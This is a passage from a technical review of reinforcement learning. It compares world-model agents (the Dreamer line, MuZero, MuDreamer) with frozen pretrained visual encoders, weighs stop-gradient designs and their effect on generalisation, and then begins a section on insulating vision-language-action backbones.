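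The third version, DreamerV3, comes from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. At each step, a recurrent network updates the memory $h_t$ from the previous memory, latent and action. The encoder combines $h_t$ with the new image $x_t$ to produce a distribution $q$, and draws the latent $z_t$ from it. A dynamics predictor sees only $h_t$ and outputs its own distribution $p$ over what the latent will be. Three further networks read $h_t$ and $z_t$ and predict the image, the reward $r_t$ and a flag $c_t$ for whether the episode continues. The loss has three parts:

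$$L_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t|h_t,z_t) - \ln p(r_t|h_t,z_t) - \ln p(c_t|h_t,z_t)$$

$$L_{\text{dyn}} = \max(1, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]), \qquad L_{\text{rep}} = \max(1, \mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)])$$

KL measures how far one distribution is from another. Both KL terms have the same value, but the first, with a weight of 1, moves the predictor towards the encoder, and the second, with a weight of 0.1, moves the encoder towards the predictor. Training therefore mostly moves the predictor.

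The imbalance matters because an encoder can make its output predictable by discarding information. Suppose the latent consists of 32 yes-or-no choices. For each one, the encoder assigns 90% probability to one answer after processing the image, while the predictor assigns it 50%. The divergence is about 0.37 per choice, or 11.8 in total. The encoder could reduce it to zero by outputting 50% for every choice, regardless of the image. Image reconstruction penalises this, since the decoder can't reconstruct the image from such a latent. The $\max$ also helps, because it makes both terms constant and so removes their gradients once the divergence falls below 1.

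The actor and critic train separately from the world model, whose weights stay fixed so that the actor can't raise its returns by changing the model to predict higher rewards. Starting from the latents of stored frames, the world model predicts about 15 steps ahead while the actor chooses the actions. The reward predictor estimates the reward at each imagined step, and the critic estimates the return after the last step. The critic learns to predict the resulting returns, and the actor learns to increase them.

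In the first Dreamer, the actor's gradient passes through the world model. Suppose the latent is $z=1$, the actor outputs $a=0.5$, and the model predicts the next latent as $z'=z+ma$ with $m=2$, so $z'=2$. The reward predictor outputs $-\tfrac12(z'-3)^2=-0.5$. The derivative of this reward with respect to $z'$ is 1. The chain rule then gives a derivative of $1\times m=2$ with respect to the action and $1\times a=0.5$ with respect to $m$.

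Dreamer applies the derivative for the action and ignores the one for $m$. With a step size of 0.1, the action rises to 0.7 and the predicted reward to $-0.18$. If training also changed $m$, then $m$ would rise to 2.05 and the predicted reward to $-0.16$, although real actions would be no more powerful than before. A stop-gradient on $z'$ would prevent the change to $m$, but it would also block the actor's gradient, which has to pass through $z'$. Dreamer therefore lets the gradient through and leaves the model's weights out of this update.

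Later versions rely less on this path. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) presented DreamerV2, which passes gradients through the model for continuous control but uses a policy-gradient rule for Atari, which needs no derivative of the model. DreamerV3 uses a policy-gradient rule for all tasks.

The table shows which weights each loss updates. Latent prediction covers both KL terms.

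| Loss | What it updates |
|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | Decoder, encoder, memory |
| Reward prediction | Reward predictor, encoder, memory |
| Prediction of the episode's end | End predictor, encoder, memory |
| Latent prediction | Dynamics predictor, encoder, memory |
| Critic's loss on imagined latents | Critic |
| Actor's loss | Actor |
| Critic's loss on stored experience (DreamerV3) | Critic, encoder, memory |

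The last row is easy to miss because Hafner and colleagues write that DreamerV3's actor and critic learn purely from imagined latents. But they also train the critic on stored experience, with a weight of 0.3, to improve its estimates where rewards are hard to predict. PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, the documentation for a reimplementation, explains that the latents "stay attached" in this loss, so the loss also trains the encoder and memory. The DreamerV3 paper doesn't say this explicitly, but it describes an experiment that stops value gradients from shaping the latent, which implies that they normally reach it.

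Unlike the detached agents of Stooke and colleagues, Dreamer, DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 only partly block task-loss gradients from the encoder. The actor's gradient never trains the encoder, but the reward-prediction gradient does. In DreamerV3, a value gradient also trains it. The targets for that gradient include the critic's own estimates, the kind of moving target that destabilised model-free encoders. The reward and value losses both train the model to predict reward, not maximise it, so they penalise overly optimistic predictions.

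### What happens without the reward gradient, or without the image gradient

In their first paper, Hafner and colleagues trained the world model to predict reward without reconstructing images, and found that this was not enough. Image reconstruction did best on most of the control tasks, and a contrastive loss solved about half of the tasks.

The DreamerV2 paper reports a more precise test on 55 Atari games. Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reward gradient or the image gradient just before it entered the latent and memory. The reward predictor still learned in both cases, so the agent could imagine rewards. The clipped record mean divides each game's score by the human world record, caps the result at 1 and averages over games. The gamer median and mean compare scores with a professional games tester's.

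| Agent | Clipped record mean | Gamer median | Gamer mean | Games better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.25 | 1.64 | 11.33 | |
| No reward gradient | 0.24 | 1.68 | 6.18 | 15 / 22 / 18 |
| No image gradient | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 3 / 51 / 1 |

The agent barely learned without the image gradient. Removing the reward gradient instead lowered two of the three averages only very slightly, but cut the gamer mean by nearly half. That drop is less serious than it looks, because a few games on which the professional scored very poorly dominate the gamer mean. Removing a normalisation step from the network cut the gamer mean by about as much while leaving the clipped record mean at 0.25.

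Hafner and colleagues suggest that features may generalise better when they aren't specific to past rewards, since performance improved in some games without the reward gradient. This is possible, but performance fell in more games than it rose, and the features weren't tested on a new reward in any game. The result is much better evidence that blocking the reward gradient did little harm. That evidence is still limited, because the agents trained on 200 million frames, far more than most robots could collect, and the loss for predicting the end of an episode presumably still trained the latent. In many Atari games an episode ends when the player runs out of lives, so that loss carries some information about the task.

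Hafner and colleagues repeated the comparison using DreamerV3 on 14 tasks from several benchmarks, blocking both task gradients that reach the encoder, reward and value. They conclude that DreamerV3's performance depends mostly on reconstruction, whereas most earlier agents learned their features mainly from reward and value. This test strengthens the first because it covers more varied tasks and blocks the value gradient as well.

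### World models trained on the task alone

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, shows that a world model can succeed without a decoder or a loss for matching future images. Starting from the latent of the current position, the model runs forward several steps and learns to predict the reward, value and policy at each one. A tree search uses the model to try out sequences of moves, and the policy learns to imitate the moves that the search explored most. Gradients from all these predictions train the encoder and the dynamics together. No loss trains the encoder to keep image details that affect none of these predictions.

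Task signals alone can be enough to train a world model, even though DreamerV2 failed without image gradients. MuZero, which was trained this way, matched or beat the best programs at chess, Go and shogi, and reached very high scores on Atari. But learning from task signals alone seems to take much more experience. The original MuZero learned from 20 billion Atari frames, a hundred times as many as DreamerV2. When DreamerV3 and MuZero both had 200 million frames, DreamerV3 did better overall with much less computation. It scored 26,432 to MuZero's 100 in Private Eye, where rewards are rare, though MuZero scored 799 to DreamerV3's 384 in Breakout. The two agents also differ in their networks and in how they choose actions, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the difference is due to the gradients.

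Hybrid models combine task losses with a label-free loss. EfficientZero added a self-supervised latent loss to MuZero and did better with limited data (Burchi and Timofte, *MuDreamer*, 2024). TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2024) trains its encoder to predict reward, value and the next latent, with a stop-gradient on the latent target. The policy's gradient does not reach the encoder, so TD-MPC2 is partly blocked, like DreamerV3, but it has no decoder and uses latent prediction instead of reconstruction.

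Burchi and Timofte's MuDreamer is a version of DreamerV3 that learns without reconstruction. It has a decoder so that researchers can see what the latent contains, but a stop-gradient prevents the decoder's loss from training the rest of the model. The latent learns from predictions of reward, value, the end of the episode and the action that led from one moment to the next. Predicting that action requires no reward or human label, so MuDreamer is not purely task-trained.

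The table gives its average scores on 20 simulated control tasks, first with plain backgrounds and then with videos of driving cars behind the simulated body. DreamerPro and TPC are other world-model agents that don't reconstruct pixels. DreamerPro uses a clustering loss, and TPC uses a contrastive loss.

| Agent | Plain background | Video background |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 739.6 | 83.6 |
| TPC | not tested | 372.8 |
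| DreamerPro | not tested | 445.2 |
| MuDreamer | 784.7 | 517.0 |

With moving video backgrounds, DreamerV3's latent mostly encoded the cars in the video and often lost the agent's body, while MuDreamer preserved the body and blurred the video. The task gradient probably explains only part of this improvement, since TPC and DreamerPro closed most of the gap to MuDreamer by replacing pixel reconstruction with a label-free loss. With plain backgrounds, MuDreamer's decoder could reconstruct the whole image from the latent, even though the latent was trained without a reconstruction gradient, so training on one task's reward and value had not removed much other image information in that setting.

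MuDreamer's ablations show that value and action prediction supply training signal that reward prediction lacks. Its average score on plain backgrounds fell to 628.8 without the value predictor, 648.0 without the action predictor and 505.4 without both. On a pole-balancing task with sparse rewards, even the full agent scored 582.0 against DreamerV3's 792.9. Without batch normalisation, which rescales features using their average and spread across a batch, the encoder's features shrank towards a constant on some tasks. The DreamerV2 ablation therefore seems to show that reward prediction provides too little signal to train a world model, not that a world model must reconstruct pixels.

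### Label-free world models without a decoder

Two Dreamer variants from 2026, NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, drop reconstruction but keep a label-free loss. NE-Dreamer uses past latents and actions to predict the encoder's output for the next image. R2-Dreamer matches the current latent to the encoder's output for the current image. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares both with DreamerV3.

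Both avoid collapse with a method called redundancy reduction, known from the image-learning method Barlow Twins. It measures the correlation $C_{ij}$ between feature $i$ on one side of a pair and feature $j$ on the other, across a batch, and minimises

$$\sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_{i\ne j} C_{ij}^2$$

The first term is small when each feature correlates strongly with its partner, and the second is small when different features carry different information. A constant feature correlates with nothing, so its $C_{ii}$ is 0 and it receives the full penalty of 1. The loss therefore penalizes collapse without requiring a decoder or negatives.

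Other models also plan without reward. DINO-WM (2024) predicts the future features of DINOv2, a vision model pretrained without labels. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) builds on an encoder that learned from internet video by predicting the latents of hidden parts of a clip. Meta then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how actions would change the latent. Both are joint-embedding predictive models, which predict latents instead of pixels.

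To use either model, a person supplies an image of the desired outcome. The planner encodes it as $z_{\text{goal}}$ and searches for the sequence of actions that minimises

$$\|\hat z_T(a_1,\dots,a_T) - z_{\text{goal}}\|$$

where $\hat z_T$ is the latent that the model predicts after those actions. There is no reward predictor, critic or trained policy, so there is no task gradient to block. The price is that the task has to fit in a picture. "Put the cup on the shelf" does, but "don't spill any" depends on what happens along the way. The distance also counts every difference that the latent records, whether or not it matters for the task.

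### Dreamer 4

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) moved most of the learning into a stage before any reward is used. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without acting in the game during training. The weights that reward trains differ across its three training phases.

1. World model: an encoder with 400 million weights learns to reconstruct video frames from which up to 90% of the patches are missing. Its weights are then frozen. A second network, a transformer with 1.6 billion weights, learns to predict the next latents from past latents and actions.
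2. Agent: the transformer also learns to predict the recorded players' actions and the rewards for each task. The gradients of both losses change the transformer's weights, while the loss for predicting video continues alongside them.
3. Imagination: the transformer is frozen too. Only the small networks for the policy and the value learn from imagined play.

Task gradients never reach Dreamer 4's encoder, but in the second phase of training, imitation and reward prediction adjust the network that makes the predictions. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey since updated, describes the world model as trained on videos without rewards, which is accurate for the encoder and for the first phase but leaves out the second.

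Dreamer 4 has a barrier in its second phase, but it works in the opposite direction to a stop-gradient. The transformer processes lists of vectors called tokens, and this phase adds agent tokens, which receive the task as input and produce the actions and rewards. Agent tokens can read image tokens, but image tokens can't read agent tokens. In the forward pass, this prevents the task from directly influencing the predicted video, so the model can't learn that asking for diamonds makes them appear. In the backward pass, gradients from the action and reward losses still flow from the agent tokens into the shared weights.

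Hafner and colleagues took a second precaution against overoptimistic predictions. They filled half of each training batch with recordings in which a player completed one of the tasks and drew the other half uniformly from all recordings. They trained the policy to imitate the first half but trained video prediction only on the second. A model trained mostly on successes would have predicted success too often, even with every reward gradient blocked.

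The full agent obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long games and an iron pickaxe in 29%. An imitation-trained agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, obtained the pickaxe in 11%. Even before training in imagination, the policy built on the world model did better than the one built on Gemma 3. Video prediction had evidently produced features useful for acting, though the world model had also trained on thousands of hours of video from the same game, while Gemma 3's pretraining was general.

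Most of what the world model learned did not even require recorded actions. On one measure of prediction accuracy, training with actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours gave 85% of the improvement from using all the actions. On another, it gave 100%.

According to a footnote in the paper, training the whole transformer during the third phase brought "small additional benefits" if the earlier losses for video, actions and rewards continued, but it required more computation. At this scale, too, blocking the reinforcement-learning gradient sacrificed little benefit. However, the transformer had already received task gradients in the second phase, so this result doesn't show what would happen without any.

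### World models built from curiosity

Keller and colleagues kept task gradients out of the world model for longer. Their agents first explored without a task, guided by an intrinsic reward that each agent computed for itself. The researchers tested 24 such rewards in three families. Curiosity rewards favour surprising or uncertain events, entropy rewards favour rarely visited situations, and competency rewards favour behaviours whose results can be reliably told apart.

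Stop-gradients kept the networks that computed the intrinsic reward from changing the world model. The reward for the eventual task trained a separate reward predictor, actor and critic, and their gradients did not enter the world model either. Each intrinsic reward could therefore affect the world model only through the experience it led the agent to collect.

In the zero-shot test, the task's actor had learned only inside this model, before the agent had collected any data for the task. On 25 simulated control tasks, many of the agents matched one that had trained on the task from the start. Those agents read the body's joint positions directly, so the result is little evidence about visual encoders. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting that the agents played from images, the best one reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score. The gap may be due more to missing experience than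 to missing features, since an agent that has never made a stone pickaxe has no data about what comes after it.

Reconstruction generally gave better zero-shot results than NE-Dreamer's or R2-Dreamer's losses, especially with images. In Craftax, however, the competency rewards worked better without reconstruction.

In the few-shot test, reward did train the world model. Keller and colleagues kept the world model and its stored experience but replaced the task's reward predictor, actor and critic with untrained ones. They trained these for 5,000 updates while the world model stayed fixed, which gave the new reward predictor time to settle before its gradient reached the pretrained features. The agent then practised the task, and the reward gradient updated the world model along with everything else.

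After 500,000 training steps in Craftax, the best pretrained agent scored 15.8, while an agent without pretraining scored 5.9 and needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. The best agent's intrinsic reward, Never Give Up, multiplies a situation's novelty within the current episode by its novelty over the agent's lifetime.

Longer training on the fixed model helped in one task and had mixed effects in another. In a simulated walking task with images, increasing the new networks' training from 5,000 to 500,000 updates improved both the zero-shot score and later adaptation. In Craftax, the zero-shot score improved with up to 50,000 updates, but adaptation got worse. Keller and colleagues suspect that the model predicted familiar situations well and unfamiliar ones poorly, so longer training tied the policy more closely to what the model already covered.

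Letting reward train the world model may explain only part of the improvement from the zero-shot to the few-shot test. Practice also gave the model new images from parts of the game that exploration had missed, and those images would have improved it through reconstruction alone. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test an agent that practises the task for just as long with the reward gradient still blocked.

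## Is it enough to freeze an encoder trained beforehand?

Dreamer 4's encoder was trained on video of the game the agent would play, then frozen. Many robotics researchers instead download an encoder that someone else trained on photographs or internet video, freeze its weights and train only the policy. This is the simplest way to block the task gradient, because the latents for a given input stay the same while the policy trains, and no label-free loss has to run alongside policy training.

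Whether freezing is enough depends largely on whether the agent has to work in the scene where it trained. In that scene, an encoder that keeps learning often does as well as a frozen one or better. When the walls, the weather or the background change, a good frozen encoder can do far better, though some frozen encoders do no better than one trained from scratch on reward.

### What freezing saves and what it gives up

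PPO usually goes over each batch of experience several times. Suppose a forward pass through the encoder takes 1 unit of computation per image and a backward pass takes 2. If the encoder is learning, going over the batch four times takes 12 units per image. A frozen encoder always gives the same latent for the same image, so the agent can compute the latent once, using 1 unit, and reuse it.

Stored latents also take less memory than images. In *Improving Computational Efficiency in Visual Reinforcement Learning via Stored Embeddings*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2021) replaced stored 84-by-84 colour images, which take 21,168 bytes each, with latents of 50 numbers, which take 200. The real saving is smaller because the actor and critic may each need their own latent, and because images can't be cropped or shifted after they are discarded. They therefore stored latents for four altered copies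 of each image. With two latents per copy, that takes 1,600 bytes, about a thirteenth of the memory for the image.

A frozen encoder can't learn to represent anything its pretraining missed, however often the agent encounters it, and the layers above can only select and recombine what they receive. In the robot imitation test where freezing cut success from 97.0% to 77.2%, *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* also reports that an encoder trained end to end from random weights reached 78.1%. Freezing therefore cancelled the whole benefit of pretraining in that test.

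Reward can shape an encoder's features before the encoder is frozen. *Online Adaptation of Visual Odometry Frontends with Image-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that adjusts the settings of a program for tracking a camera's motion. Its encoder was trained by reinforcement learning on a simplified version of the task before its weights were frozen, so its features had already been shaped by reward.

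The table shows how each encoder in the comparisons below learned. The strict form of the design trains the encoder without reward or human labels, so only the encoders marked "none" qualify.

| Encoder | What it learned to do | Human labels or text |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, DINOv3 | Give matching features to different views of an image | None |
| MAE, MVP, VC-1 | Fill in hidden patches of an image | None |
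| I-JEPA | Predict the latents of hidden patches | None |
| MoCo v2 | Pick out the matching view among others | None |
| VIP | Estimate from video how far a scene is from a goal image | None |
| R3M | Match video frames by time and by description | Text |
| CLIP, SigLIP2 | Match images with captions | Text |
| ImageNet classifiers | Sort photographs into categories | Labels |

VIP is a borderline case, since it learns a value function, but it does so without reward labels.

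A frozen encoder may work about as well when it is pretrained without labels. Yuan, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a frozen ImageNet classifier and then swapped in MoCo v2, which learns without labels. With unfamiliar videos playing behind the simulated body, the agents scored 600 with the classifier and 585 with MoCo v2 on walking, 154 and 150 on running, and 852 and 856 on standing.

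### Training a robot in simulation on frozen features

*One Phase Is Enough*, by Marangola, Bronars and colleagues, aims to train a robot arm on camera images in simulation so that it works in a real laboratory with no further training. The usual method has two phases. A teacher policy learns by reinforcement learning from the simulator's exact object positions, then a student policy learns to imitate the teacher from images. Their method, DRIFT, skips the teacher and trains the image policy directly on reward.

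1. A frozen DINOv3 encoder with 22 million weights splits the image from a wrist camera into 196 patches and outputs 384 numbers for each.
2. A small trainable network, called attention pooling, condenses the patches into a short list of vectors with 64 numbers each.
3. A three-layer transformer combines these vectors with the arm's joint positions and velocities and outputs a movement.
4. PPO trains the pooling network and the transformer on reward. The critic reads the simulator's exact state instead of images, so its gradient has no path to the encoder in the first place.

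A stop-gradient on the patch features also blocks the actor's gradient. Reward still determines which patches the policy relies on, but not how the encoder represents them. Using patches mattered because a single summary vector was too coarse on its own for precise work.

Marangola and colleagues give two reasons for freezing the encoder. First, it speeds up training, because backpropagation took up most of the training time when the encoder was trainable. Second, simulated images don't look quite like real ones, and further updates could specialise the features to the simulator's appearance. The second reason is an argument for protecting the encoder from the training images as much as from the reward, since a label-free loss on the same images might specialise it too.

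The arm had to lift a cube, push a T-shaped block into place, and insert a peg into a hole with 2 mm of clearance. Each cell gives the success rate in simulation, then in reality.

| Task | DRIFT, frozen encoder | Imitation, frozen encoder | Imitation, trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 99.7% → 100% | 96.4% → 100% | not reported |
| Push a T-shaped block | 99.3% → 76.7% | 93.6% → 30.0% | 92.1% → 16.7% |
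| Insert a peg | 82.3% → 66.7% | 78.5% → 23.3% | 74.6% → 6.7% |

DRIFT and imitation both used a frozen encoder, so DRIFT's large lead supports learning from reward over copying a teacher, but is not evidence for freezing. The same is true of a test in which policies trained on one black cube had to lift four unfamiliar objects. DRIFT succeeded 88.8% of the time and imitation 50.0%.

Only the last two columns test freezing. Training the encoder barely changed success in simulation but lowered it in reality, which fits the worry about specialisation. The counts are small, though. In 30 trials each, the frozen encoder had nine successes with the block and the trained one had five, and with the peg they had seven and two. All methods had the same computing budget, so the policy with the slower, trainable encoder probably learned from less experience. These policies were also trained with an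 imitation loss. For reinforcement learning, Marangola and colleagues showed that unfreezing the encoder slows training, but they didn't test how such a policy transfers.

Their comparison of seven frozen encoders on the peg task shows that freezing does not guarantee success on a real robot. They tested the best three on the robot. DINOv3's small transformer fell from 82.2% success in simulation to 66.7% on the robot. SigLIP2 fell from 73.2% to 10.0%, and a convolutional version of DINOv3 from 73.4% to 3.3%, or one success in 30. The convolutional encoder had learned without labels, and its simulation score did not predict its failure on the robot.

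### Freezing some layers or slowing them down

Several methods compromise between freezing an encoder and training it fully. In one, SEER, Chen, Lee and colleagues trained an agent's whole encoder at first, then froze the lower layers, which settle early. Given the same amount of computation, an Atari agent scored 277 in Bank Heist with SEER and 146 without it. Final performance stayed about the same. SEER saves computation but offers little protection, because the task gradient has already trained the lower layers by the time they are frozen.

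In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) pretrained a ResNet-18 on photographs with MoCo v2's contrastive loss, giving more weight to the image alterations the network handled worst. They froze the first three of its four groups of layers from the start of reinforcement learning and trained the last group inside DreamerV3, whose losses include reward prediction. After 100,000 steps on three simulated control tasks, the agent averaged 836.7, compared with 458.6 for plain DreamerV3. After a million steps on 16 tasks, the gap was much smaller, 828 to 802.6, so the main benefit was faster early learning. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from freezing the layers and how much from pretraining.

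A lower learning rate is a softer compromise. In *VRL3* (2022), Wang, Luo and colleagues trained an encoder to classify ImageNet photographs, then continued on a simulated robot hand, first with 25 human demonstrations per task and then by trial and error. In both later stages the critic's gradient reached the encoder and the actor's did not. The encoder's learning rate was

$$\alpha_{\text{enc}} = \beta_{\text{enc}}\,\alpha$$

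where $\alpha$ is the rate for the actor and critic. At $\beta_{\text{enc}} = 0.01$ the encoder learns a hundred times more slowly. The aim was to keep noisy early gradients from wrecking the pretrained features.

Wang and colleagues also varied the stages in which the encoder could learn, while the actor and critic always trained as usual. An encoder frozen after ImageNet did better than one trained only on the demonstrations, which were too few. An encoder trained only by trial and error beat both, and one trained in all three stages did best. However, $\beta_{\text{enc}}$ needs careful tuning, as it was the only setting introduced by VRL3 that was both important and sensitive.

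### In the scene where the agent trained

All tests of these compromises took place in the environment where the agent learned. Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues (2023) made the broadest such comparison of fully frozen encoders in *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex*. They assembled 17 tasks, from manipulating objects with a robot hand to finding objects in a house, and trained policies by imitation or reinforcement learning.

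No frozen encoder was best everywhere. R3M scored 96.0% on a set of table-top arm tasks but 22.7% at finding objects in houses, where CLIP was best with 56.6% and an encoder frozen at random weights scored about 19%. The larger MVP encoder averaged 67.5% success, compared with 47.4% for a transformer trained from scratch on the tasks and 20.4% for the same transformer frozen at random weights.

Majumdar and colleagues then trained their own encoder, VC-1, to fill in hidden patches of images from ImageNet and over 4,000 hours of first-person video. It beat the best earlier encoder by 1.2 points on average, but still did worse on some tasks. Adapting it improved its results substantially, whether they used the task's own loss or continued the patch-filling on images from the task. The second method suits the strict design well because it adapts the encoder to what the agent sees without using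 the task gradient.

Frozen encoders have done worse inside world models. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of them in DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, connecting each to the agent through one trainable linear layer. Agents that trained an encoder from scratch learned equally fast or faster in most cases. Even autoencoders pretrained on images from the same tasks didn't help.

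To find out why, Schneider and colleagues examined the world models on a pendulum swing-up task. The agents with frozen encoders predicted the next latent about as well as the others but predicted reward less accurately. Across encoders, an agent's performance correlated at −0.66 with its reward error and at −0.22 with its error in predicting latents. They conclude that the frozen features may lack information about reward.

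This is hard to reconcile with the DreamerV2 experiment, in which blocking the reward gradient did little harm. But DreamerV2's encoder kept learning to reconstruct new images and to fit the model's predictions, so the problem may be that frozen features can't change at all. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Jones, Zhou and Pattinson, makes that explanation less likely for learning speed. They let a pretrained encoder train fully inside DreamerV3, and it still learned no faster than one trained from scratch. They suspect this is because DreamerV3's small convolutional encoder learns quickly.

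### When the scene changes

Freezing looks better when the agent has to work in surroundings it never trained in. When Yuan and colleagues let the task loss update their ImageNet encoder instead of freezing it, the agent's scores against unfamiliar video backgrounds fell from 600 to 455 for walking, from 150 to 122 for running, and from 852 to 771 for standing. This comparison tests blocking directly because both conditions used the same pretrained encoder.

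Two details of Yuan and colleagues' agent, PIE-G, show that design choices remain even when the encoder's weights are frozen. The policy reads an early layer of the encoder. When the scene's colours were changed, features from the second of four groups of layers gave a walking score of 884 and those from the last gave 306, probably because late layers keep an object's category but lose its outline. The encoder also rescales its features by their current average and spread, which Yuan and colleagues recompute in the new scene, so it still adapts slightly to what it sees.

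Schneider and colleagues found that frozen encoders did not help their world-model agents, even under visual change. But the changes were mild, because training had included 80% of the possible colours, sizes or objects and the test used the other 20%. Jones and colleagues repeated this kind of test with a robot arm picking up objects and got the same result, with DreamerV3's own encoder doing best. Then they changed the table's texture, which had never varied in training. The agent trained from scratch now did worse than one acting at random, and the arm tended to turn its camera away from the table. Agents with fully fine-tuned encoders failed in the same way. The best agent used a DINOv2 encoder in which only the last quarter of the layers had been trained, and it lost 28% of its return.

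In a driving simulator, fog, rain and darkness cut the return of the agent trained from scratch by 79% in the milder conditions and 87% in the harsher ones. With frozen DINOv2, the return fell by 6% and 33%. Training the last quarter of the layers, rather than freezing them all, gave the highest return under the hardest change in three of four combinations of task and encoder. The agent with a frozen CLIP encoder drove poorly even in good weather. Jones and colleagues gave the agent only CLIP's single summary vector, which holds little detail about where things are.

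In the same experiments, full fine-tuning ruined how well the encoders' features could classify ImageNet photographs. Across the pretrained encoders, this ability correlated strongly with return under the hardest change (0.92 for driving and 0.86 for the arm), whereas performance in the training scene did not. These figures are rough because each agent had only three training runs, but they fit the idea that task gradients overwrite something useful.

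In the newest replication, *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) isolated the visual changes that lower agents' success rates. They trained agents to find an object in one of five simulated houses, then changed the house's appearance without moving the walls, objects or starting points. In the fully changed house, the wall and floor materials, lighting, sky, objects and clutter all differed. The table gives the success rates.

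| Agent | Training house | Fully changed house |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, encoder trained on reward | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| The same, with altered colours in training | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| PPO, frozen MAE | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| PPO, frozen I-JEPA | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| PPO, frozen DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| TD-MPC2, frozen DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

All the PPO agents look equally good in the training house. In the changed house, the agent with frozen DINOv2 succeeds more than twice as often as the one trained end to end, while frozen MAE does not help. All three frozen encoders were pretrained without labels, so the pretraining method or its data must account for the differences between them. DreamerV3's performance dropped least, but five of its 25 runs had never learned the training house, so their performance had little room to fall.

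When Srivastava and colleagues replaced only the target object with another of the same type, such as a different bed, the image as a whole barely changed, but the end-to-end PPO agent's success fell from 0.94 to 0.58. The agent had apparently learned to recognise one particular bed, which is the kind of narrowing a reward gradient might cause. The agents with frozen encoders stayed at 0.82 or above, as did the world-model agents that trained their own encoders. New wall and floor materials hurt every agent, including those with DINOv2.

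Here frozen features helped a world model, contrary to what Schneider and colleagues found. Srivastava and colleagues suggest three possible reasons, none of which they tested: the earlier agents had seen similar changes during training, their simulated scenes looked different, and the frozen features reached the world model through only one linear layer. None of the eight agents fine-tuned DINOv2, so the experiment shows the value of good pretraining more clearly than the value of freezing the encoder.

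*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) reports that DINO-WM, which plans directly on frozen DINOv2 features, is not robust to changed backgrounds and distracting objects. *JEPA-Bisim* adds a second, smaller encoder on top, trained without reward to give similar latents to situations that develop in the same way under the same actions. With this addition, changing the background did not lower the planner's success on average. When the visual encoder underneath was trained from scratch instead, the same change lowered success by 29.4%.

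## Should a robot's action module train the vision-language model beneath it?

An encoder such as DINOv2 can represent an image of a kitchen table, but it can't process the instruction "put the spoon in the bin". Many robots therefore use a vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text. Researchers add a smaller network, called the action module or action expert, which takes the vision-language model's internal vectors as input and outputs movements. The combined system is a vision-language-action model, and the vision-language model inside it, called the backbone, serves as the encoder. Wulff and Cangelosi point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) that the action module gets information about the scene only through the backbone's features, so it inherits any weakness in them.

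The task loss here trains the robot to reproduce the movements of human operators, not to maximize reward. Insulation keeps the action module's gradient out of the backbone, but the backbone usually still receives another task gradient because it learns to predict the same movements as discrete symbols, called action tokens. This is a relaxed form of the design; a strict version would train the backbone without any imitation loss.

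Early results favoured insulating the backbone from the action module's gradient, mainly because this helped robots follow instructions. Several comparisons from 2026 found that robots and simulated cars did their tasks better when the gradient reached the backbone. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what else trains the backbone and in what each test measures.

### Why these robots have two ways to predict a movement

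A language model generates one token at a time, which is slow. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of π0-FAST, which generates movements as tokens and takes about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. A related model, π0, uses an action module instead and can issue new commands ten times a second. The paper and both models come from the robotics company Physical Intelligence.

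The action module trains by flow matching. It learns to remove random noise from recorded movements, much as the image generators did with latents. To act, it starts from pure noise and removes it in a few steps, which gives smooth, precise movements.

Action tokens describe the same movements more coarsely. The most common scheme, FAST, breaks a stretch of movement into frequency components, rounds them and replaces each common combination with a single symbol. The backbone can then learn to predict movements with the same cross-entropy loss it used for words. An insulated model uses these tokens only in training, because the action module produces the movements when the robot acts.

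The argument for insulating the vision-language model from the action module's gradients is that the module starts with random weights. As in the linear model of fine-tuning, an untrained head passes back gradients in arbitrary directions, which could damage features the vision-language model learned through internet-scale training.

### Where the stop-gradients sit

Both networks are transformers. In each attention layer, every vector produces a query, a key and a value. The layer compares each vector's query with the keys of the others, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and gives the vector the weighted average of their values. The action module uses the backbone's keys and values, but the backbone never uses the action module's.

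Driess and colleagues write the weights as a matrix, with the subscript $b$ for the backbone and $a$ for the action module:

$$\begin{pmatrix} P_{bb} & 0 \\ P_{ab} & P_{aa} \end{pmatrix} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\begin{pmatrix} Q_b K_b^\top & 0 \\ Q_a\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b^\top) & Q_a K_a^\top \end{pmatrix} + A\right)$$

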